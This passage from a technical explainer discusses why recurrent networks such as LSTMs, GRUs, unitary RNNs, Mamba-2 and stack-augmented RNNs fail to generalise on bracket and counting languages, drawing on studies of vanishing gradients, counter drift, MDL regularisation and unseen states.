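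A simple network has difficulty keeping the factor near 1 because storing information securely requires a small factor. With $w = 2$ and no input, the unit settles at about 0.96 or −0.96, and these two values could record a round or a square bracket. The factor at both values is only about 0.17, so small disturbances die out. But the learning signal is multiplied by the same factor at each step, so only about 0.00000002 of it is left after ten steps.

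In an LSTM, the direct path from one cell state to the next has no weight matrix or tanh, so each step multiplies the signal by only the forget gate $f_t$. If the gate stays at 0.999, about 90% of the signal survives 100 steps, but the network has to learn such a value. If the gate's weights and bias start near zero, the gate starts near 0.5, and less than 0.1% of the signal survives 11 steps. Starting the bias at 5 instead raises the gate's initial value to about 0.993, which preserves about half the signal over 100 steps.

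Vanishing gradients typically cause more errors on the training strings themselves as dependencies get longer. If a network makes no errors on training strings with long dependencies and fails only on longer ones, a different cause is more likely.

### A network that never forgets

A unitary network avoids the problem by fixing the factor at exactly 1. Bernardy and Lappin (2022), in *Assessing the Unitary RNN as an End-to-End Compositional Model of Syntax*, use the update

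$$h_t = Q_t h_{t-1}, \qquad Q_t = e^{S(x_t)},$$

where the matrix $S(x_t)$ contains numbers learned for the current symbol above its diagonal and the same numbers with opposite signs below it. The exponential of such a matrix is always a rotation. Rotations change neither the length of a vector nor the distance between two vectors, so the learning signal keeps its strength over any number of steps, and two different states never become the same. In the terms used earlier, this is a linear recurrence with a matrix that is not diagonal.

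A network that cannot forget needs another way to deal with closed brackets. In related work, Bernardy and Lappin found that the matrices for matching brackets had become almost exact inverses, so a closing bracket undoes the rotation of its partner. After `( [ ]` the state is

$$Q_{]}\,Q_{[}\,Q_{(}\,h_0 \approx Q_{(}\,h_0,$$

the same as after `(` alone. The order of the open brackets survives because rotations in three or more dimensions generally do not commute.

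Bernardy and Lappin compared this unitary network with an LSTM on strings with five types of bracket. They trained both on 102,400 strings of exactly 20 symbols and varied the nesting depth between training and testing, from 3 to 9. They grouped the errors by how many brackets of a different type open between a bracket and its partner. The LSTM was almost perfect with none and did worst with three or four. The unitary network did worst on inner pairs and was close to perfect on outer pairs with many such brackets. Each network's worst group was better for the unitary network than for the LSTM at every size, and the smallest unitary network had 444 parameters, compared with the LSTM's 924.

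These results are weak evidence about vanishing gradients. In a string of 20 symbols, at most 18 separate a bracket from its partner, and even if the signal were multiplied by 0.9 at each step, about 15% would remain at that distance. The advantage more likely comes from how easily rotations undo one another. The advantage also did not extend to $a^m b^n c^m d^n$, a language with two crossing counts, where the LSTMs generally did better on lengths not seen in training.

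The LSTMs had the lower loss on the bracket test strings even though they closed brackets less reliably. The loss also covers predictions of opening brackets, so a network can lower it without getting better at closing brackets.

### Three ways to lose count

The fourth cause, drift, is easiest to observe in a network with one unit. El-Naggar and colleagues trained single-unit LSTMs, GRUs and simple networks with ReLU on 10,000 Dyck-1 strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on 100 strings of 1,000 symbols. They trained ten LSTMs and ten GRUs. For ReLU, they trained 30 networks and kept the ten best, because many did not learn the task at all. The table gives averages, and a string counts as correct only if every prediction in it is right:

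| Network | Training strings correct | Strings of 52–100 symbols correct | Position of first error in strings of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 917 |
| ReLU | 97.9% | 74.2% | 872 |
| GRU | 100% | 92.5% | 473 |

Only one network, a ReLU, got any of the 1,000-symbol strings completely right, and it did so for just 4% of them. The LSTMs' near-perfect scores on strings twice the training length did not predict this failure.

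To find out how the counts went wrong, the researchers used a string of 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones. The count should reach zero at position 1,000. Most LSTMs failed shortly before that point because they had subtracted slightly too much. Most ReLU networks failed exactly at position 1,000, with a count still above zero. The GRUs failed soon after the first closing brackets because they subtract especially large amounts when the count is high.

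A leaking forget gate would explain the LSTMs' errors. Suppose each bracket multiplies the old count by 0.999 before adding or subtracting 1. After 25 opening and 24 closing brackets, the counter holds 0.39 instead of 1, which a network can still distinguish from zero, so the leak is small enough not to cause errors on any training string. But after 500 opening brackets the counter holds only 394, and it reaches zero after 332 closing brackets, which is 168 brackets too early. With a gate of 0.9999, the counter would still reach zero 24 brackets too early.

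A gated network can count exactly only if its gates reach 1 (saturate), and El-Naggar and colleagues rarely found gates that did. A ReLU counter doesn't need saturation, only equal steps up and down, which may be why the only network that partly succeeded used ReLU. Among LSTMs saved at different stages of training, those with a lower validation loss tended to make their first error later, and the loss explained about half of the variation in when that error occurred. But the loss fell more and more slowly, and training for 100 passes was no better than training for 30.

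The LSTM and the ReLU network can represent a counter, and most of these networks had fitted the training strings, so the first two causes do not explain the failure well. The remaining question is why training did not produce an exact counter.

### When the correct network does not have the lowest loss

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, examined the training objective as a possible cause. Following the method of Weiss and colleagues, they set the weights of an LSTM with three hidden units by hand so that it gives the right probabilities for $a^n b^n$ at every $n$. They then trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings, including different amounts of data, initial weights and methods for reducing overfitting.

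The network with the best validation loss had seen strings with $n$ up to 21. It was correct up to $n = 72$ and then began to accept strings with one *b* too few. On strings with $n$ up to 1,500, it still predicted 77% of the symbols that can be known in advance. Its average training loss was 0.358, the same as the hand-built network's to three digits. Another network, trained without a weight penalty or early stopping, had a lower loss of 0.357 but only 65% accuracy.

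The loss can be so uninformative partly because long strings are rare in the training distribution. Each string grows by another *a* and *b* with probability 0.7, so the chance of drawing one with $n \geq 73$ is $0.7^{73}$, about five in a trillion. An error that occurs only in such strings has almost no effect on the loss, even with an enormous training set. A network can also lower its loss by matching accidental frequencies in the 950 training strings, which a correct network does not do.

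The usual protection against overfitting is a penalty on large weights. L1 sums the weights' absolute values, and L2 sums their squares. Both discourage the network from learning a counter, because a counter relies on saturated gates, which need large weights. Many weights in the hand-built network are 127 or 254, and a single weight of 127 adds 16,129 to the L2 penalty.

Minimum description length (MDL) instead charges for information. It looks for the network $H$ that minimises

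$$|H| + |D:H|,$$

where $|H|$ is the number of bits needed to write down the network and $|D:H|$ is the number needed to encode the training data $D$ with the network's predictions. The second term is the usual loss. For the first, Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and encode the sign, the numerator and the denominator. An integer with $L$ binary digits takes $2L+1$ bits. The weight 127 therefore costs 19 bits, while 0.737, or 737/1000, costs 43.

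The researchers computed each objective for the two networks and for many slightly altered versions of them. The table gives the lowest values they found, with a penalty strength of 0.1 for L1 and L2:

| Objective | Near the hand-built network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Usual loss with L1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| Usual loss with L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

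Only MDL ranks the correct network first. However, the comparison somewhat disadvantages trained networks, because gradient descent produces weights with many digits, and rounding them more coarsely might shorten the description without changing the network's behaviour. Lan and colleagues also searched only small neighbourhoods, so a network that scores better under L1 or L2 might exist elsewhere.

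A more direct test is to start training from the correct weights. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, did this with hand-built and previously discovered networks for several languages. Gradient descent moved away from the correct weights for $a^n b^n$, $a^n b^n c^n$ and Dyck-1, with or without a penalty. Without a penalty, the loss on test strings rose only slightly. On Dyck-1, it went from 0.8% to 1.0% above the lowest possible value, compared with 5.0% under an L1 penalty and 4.4% under L2.

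Gradient descent cannot minimise a description length, which changes in jumps. For MDL, the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to many networks and keeps the better ones. The table shows how far the loss on Dyck-2 test strings was above the lowest possible value when the search began with the correct network:

| Objective | Search may change only the weights | Search may also change the structure |
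|---|---|---|
| MDL | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| L1 | 2.8% | 16.1% |
| L2 | 11.2% | 21.3% |
| No penalty | 19.5% | 12.5% |

MDL did best in both cases, but in the second it also replaced the exact solution with another network. The new network was 252 bits shorter and needed only about nine more bits to encode the training data, so it had the better score. With about 30 times as many training strings, the exact network would have scored better. The test covered only strings of up to ten symbols, which are too short to show how these networks handle deep nesting.

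Neither study shows that MDL can find a stack from a random start. An earlier search with the same method failed on Dyck-2, and Abudy and colleagues attribute that failure to the limits of the search. Changing the objective can therefore remove the third cause without removing the second.

### States that training never visited

Large linear recurrent networks can fail on long inputs even when the task requires no counting. For example, the perplexity of Mamba-2 can rise sharply once a text exceeds the training length. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) propose that this happens because the network reaches states that never occurred in training. Training normally starts every text from a state of zeros, so a network trained on texts of 2,048 tokens learns to use only the states that arise within 2,048 steps of that starting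 state.

In a small Mamba-2 model, the spread of the numbers in the state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048. Another test measured how much a prediction changes when the network reads only the recent part of a text. In models that failed on long texts, the first tokens still strongly influenced predictions thousands of steps later, although they should hardly matter by then.

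A Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters, trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, failed on longer texts only after it had seen more than 7.5 times the amount of data usually recommended for its size. If too little training were the cause, the model would have failed early and improved with more data.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested their explanation by changing the initial state during a short period of extra training. They tried four methods on Mamba-2 models with 370 million, 780 million and 1.3 billion parameters:

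| Initial state | Result after 100 training steps |
|---|---|
| Random noise | helps the smallest model slightly, fails for the other two |
| Noise with the mean and spread of real final states | helps the two smaller models, fails for the largest |
| The final state from a different text ("state passing") | all three work up to 32,000 tokens |
| The final state from the previous part of the same text | all three work up to 32,000 tokens |

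The closer the initial states were to those that really occur, the better the method worked, which is good evidence for the explanation. The two texts used in state passing can be unrelated, so the network does not have to train on longer texts. After 500 steps of training with state passing, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on 2,000 tokens worked on up to 128,000 tokens. State passing kept the spread of the numbers in the state steady beyond the training length. It also made those numbers larger at almost every position, so their size alone was not the problem.

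State passing helped less when the network had to store an exact sequence. A Mamba-2 model that learned to copy sequences of 50 to 100 symbols got 27% of the symbols right at length 300 without state passing and 47% with it, so unfamiliar states were evidently part of the problem.

The researchers did not test nested brackets, where state passing would probably help the network handle longer strings but not deeper nesting. If the initial state comes from an unrelated string, that string's unclosed brackets don't affect the correct answers, so the network learns to ignore them. Passing the state between consecutive parts of one long string would be more useful, because a closing bracket in one part can match an opening bracket in an earlier part.

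### Adding a stack

Another way to investigate a failure is to give the network the memory it seems to lack and train it on the same strings. In the networks of *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*, the stack is a list $s^{(0)}, s^{(1)}, \dots$ with the top item first. At each step, the network does the following:

1. It reads the top item and adds it, multiplied by learned weights, to the previous hidden state.
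2. It computes the new hidden state from this sum and the current symbol.
3. From the new hidden state, it computes its prediction, a new item $n_t$, and the weight $p_t$ for a push, which leaves $1-p_t$ for a pop.
4. It mixes the stacks that a push and a pop would produce.

The last step uses these equations:

$$\begin{aligned}
s_t^{(0)} &= p_t\, n_t + (1-p_t)\, s_{t-1}^{(1)} \\
s_t^{(i)} &= p_t\, s_{t-1}^{(i-1)} + (1-p_t)\, s_{t-1}^{(i+1)} \quad (i \geq 1)
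\end{aligned}$$

This is the same kind of mixture as in Bernardy's RUSS, but without the option of leaving the stack unchanged. Researchers call such a stack differentiable because its contents change smoothly with the weights, as gradient descent requires.

Suppose the network stores a square bracket as 0.9 and a round one as 0.3, and offers 0 as the new item at a closing bracket. The table shows the top three items of the stack while it reads `[ ( )`, first with exact operations and then with 95% of the weight on the right one:

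| Symbol | Exact | 95% |
|---|---|---|
| `[` | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.86, 0, 0 |
| `(` | 0.3, 0.9, 0 | 0.29, 0.81, 0 |
| `)` | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.77, 0.01, 0.04 |

The network can still recognise 0.77 as a square bracket, but the next pair inside the square bracket reduces the value by about another tenth. Later pairs reduce it by less, because part of what moved deeper into the stack (the 0.04 in the last row) returns to the top, but only about 0.05 is left after 50 pairs. A differentiable stack's memory therefore also fades over long distances, unless the network learns to push and pop almost completely.

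In the experiments, networks trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and were tested on strings of 52 to 100. The table gives the average share of test strings with no errors over ten runs:

| Network | Dyck-2 | Dyck-3 | Dyck-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.4% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Simple network with a stack | 99.99% | 80.0% | 99.85% |
| LSTM with a stack | 87.5% | 55.5% | 98.2% |

The networks for Dyck-6 had 12 hidden units instead of eight, five numbers per stack item instead of one, and three times as many training strings. With one number per item, no network got more than about 60% of the Dyck-6 strings right. Dyck-3 has fewer types of bracket, and its 80% score came from eight perfect runs and two complete failures. At least one of the failed runs got only 7.8% of its own training strings right. Identical networks succeeded from other random starts, so the failures came from training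 and not from a limit on what the network can represent.

### Keeping many possible stacks

An ordinary stack has trouble with ambiguous strings, such as those in the language of all $a^n b^n$ and $a^n b^{2n}$ described earlier. DuSell and Chiang (2020), in *Learning Context-Free Languages with Nondeterministic Stack RNNs*, therefore built a stack module that follows every possible series of operations at once. A small LSTM gives a weight to each operation, and the weight of a series is the product of the weights of its operations. The module then reports how likely each symbol is to be on top:

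$$r_t(y) = \frac{\text{total weight of all series that leave } y \text{ on top}}{\text{total weight of all series}}$$

The number of series grows exponentially, but many share parts of their stacks, so the module can store each shared part once. The computation still takes time proportional to the cube of the string's length.

This module had no clear advantage on Dyck-2, because all the networks with stacks, including two with ordinary differentiable stacks, quickly came close to the best possible loss. DuSell and Chiang suggest that Dyck-2 is easy to learn with a stack because using the stack helps at every point in the string. On several tasks, networks with ordinary stacks did better than those with the new module when tested on strings longer than those in training.

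The module also had its own version of the vanishing gradient. If a correct prediction depends on a long series of operations, the learning signal for each of them is proportional to the probability of the series. If push, pop and replace start out equally likely, a particular series of 20 operations has a probability of about three in ten billion. DuSell and Chiang (2021), in *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Differentiable Nondeterministic Stacks*, replaced the probabilities with positive weights of any size, which the module normalises only when the network reads the stack. They also let the network see the state of the simulated automaton. With both changes, it came within 0.05 nats per symbol of the lowest possible loss on all five context-free tasks, including one on which the first version had done worse than an ordinary stack. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

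In *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs*, DuSell and Chiang (2022) then proved that networks of this kind can recognise every context-free language and some others. Their networks learned to copy a word after a marker, which a single ordinary stack cannot do.

### What success with an added stack implies

If a network with a stack succeeds where a plain one fails on the same strings, the strings contain enough information and gradient descent can use it. The researcher can then rule out faulty data or an unsuitable score as the cause of the plain network's failure. The result also shows that a stack makes the right rule easier to learn. But adding a stack does not guarantee success, as the stack-LSTM's failure on deeply nested agreement showed.

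But success with a stack does not show that the plain network lacks the capacity for the task. The stack can grow with the input and the plain network's state cannot, so the comparison is unequal for unlimited nesting. Up to a fixed depth, the plain network may have enough memory, but training may still fail to find the right weights. On Dyck-2, the plain LSTMs scored 1.4%, but Bhattamishra and colleagues' better-tuned LSTMs reached 75% at the same lengths without a stack, so much of the original gap was due to training.

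A fairer comparison would limit the nesting depth in both training and test so that the plain network provably has enough units. It would also give both networks the same search for training settings. If the plain network still fails, the researcher can load hand-written weights that solve the task at that depth and compare their loss with the trained network's. If the hand-written weights have a clearly lower loss, training missed the solution. If their loss is equal or higher, that would suggest the objective doesn't favor the solution.
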